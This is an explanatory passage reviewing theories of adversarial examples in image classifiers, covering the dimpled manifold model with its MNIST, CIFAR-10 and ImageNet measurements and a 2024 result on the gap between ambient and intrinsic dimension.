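*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes training as two phases. The decision boundary first moves very close to the thin surface where natural images lie, and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore perpendicular to the surface, so perturbations look like noise rather than the target class.

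Both phases are visible in small synthetic examples. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then stopped falling, as expected under the model. The model also provides another explanation for the experiment with mislabeled images. The perturbations shift the images across the boundary, and the new network's boundary bends to fit the shifted images and their new labels, ending up close to the old one. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

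To test the model on real data, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image surface with an autoencoder and ran attacks restricted to directions along or perpendicular to that surface. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the length of a vector divided by the length of its part along the surface. The last two compare the distance to the nearest adversarial example under each restriction with the distance for an unrestricted attack.

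| Dataset | Random vector | Adversarial perturbation | Distance along the surface | Distance perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

Attacks along the surface had to go about four to six times as far, which the model and a linear margin explain equally well. A linear margin predicts that the distance along the surface grows by the factor in the second column, and the measured factors are within about 12% of that. The adversarial perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the surface, but a random vector would be too, because the surface has so few dimensions. The perturbations were less perpendicular than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet, and only slightly more perpendicular on CIFAR-10.

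The approximation is also coarse. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the autoencoder's reconstruction was farther from the original image than the nearest adversarial example was, by both error measures the paper reports. In the 2024 thesis, Bell still treats the dimpled manifold model as a hypothesis.

The same numbers can be used to test the prediction about queries, and only the CIFAR-10 result is in the direction the model implies. If the margin is linear, searching only along the approximate surface would take 3.6 times fewer probes than random probing on MNIST and 1.4 times fewer on ImageNet, but 1.3 times more on CIFAR-10.

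### Excess ambient dimension

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) study the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number that the data occupy. They prove that a larger gap makes a normally trained two-layer ReLU network more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the data space, without affecting its accuracy on samples from that space.

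Each gradient-descent update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training images. If the data lie in a linear subspace, these updates can't change the part of the weights perpendicular to it, so without weight decay that part keeps its random initial value. It has no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can use it to change the score. The more unused dimensions there are, the more of these random weights the attacker can exploit at once.

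This explanation fits photographs less well, because they vary at least a little in every direction. The gradients of ImageNet classifiers have more energy per dimension at low spatial frequencies. If leftover random weights caused most of the vulnerability, gradients should be relatively strong at high frequencies, where photographs vary least. Universal perturbations computed on one network also often fool others. A perturbation that exploits one network's leftover random weights shouldn't do this, because each network starts from unrelated random weights.
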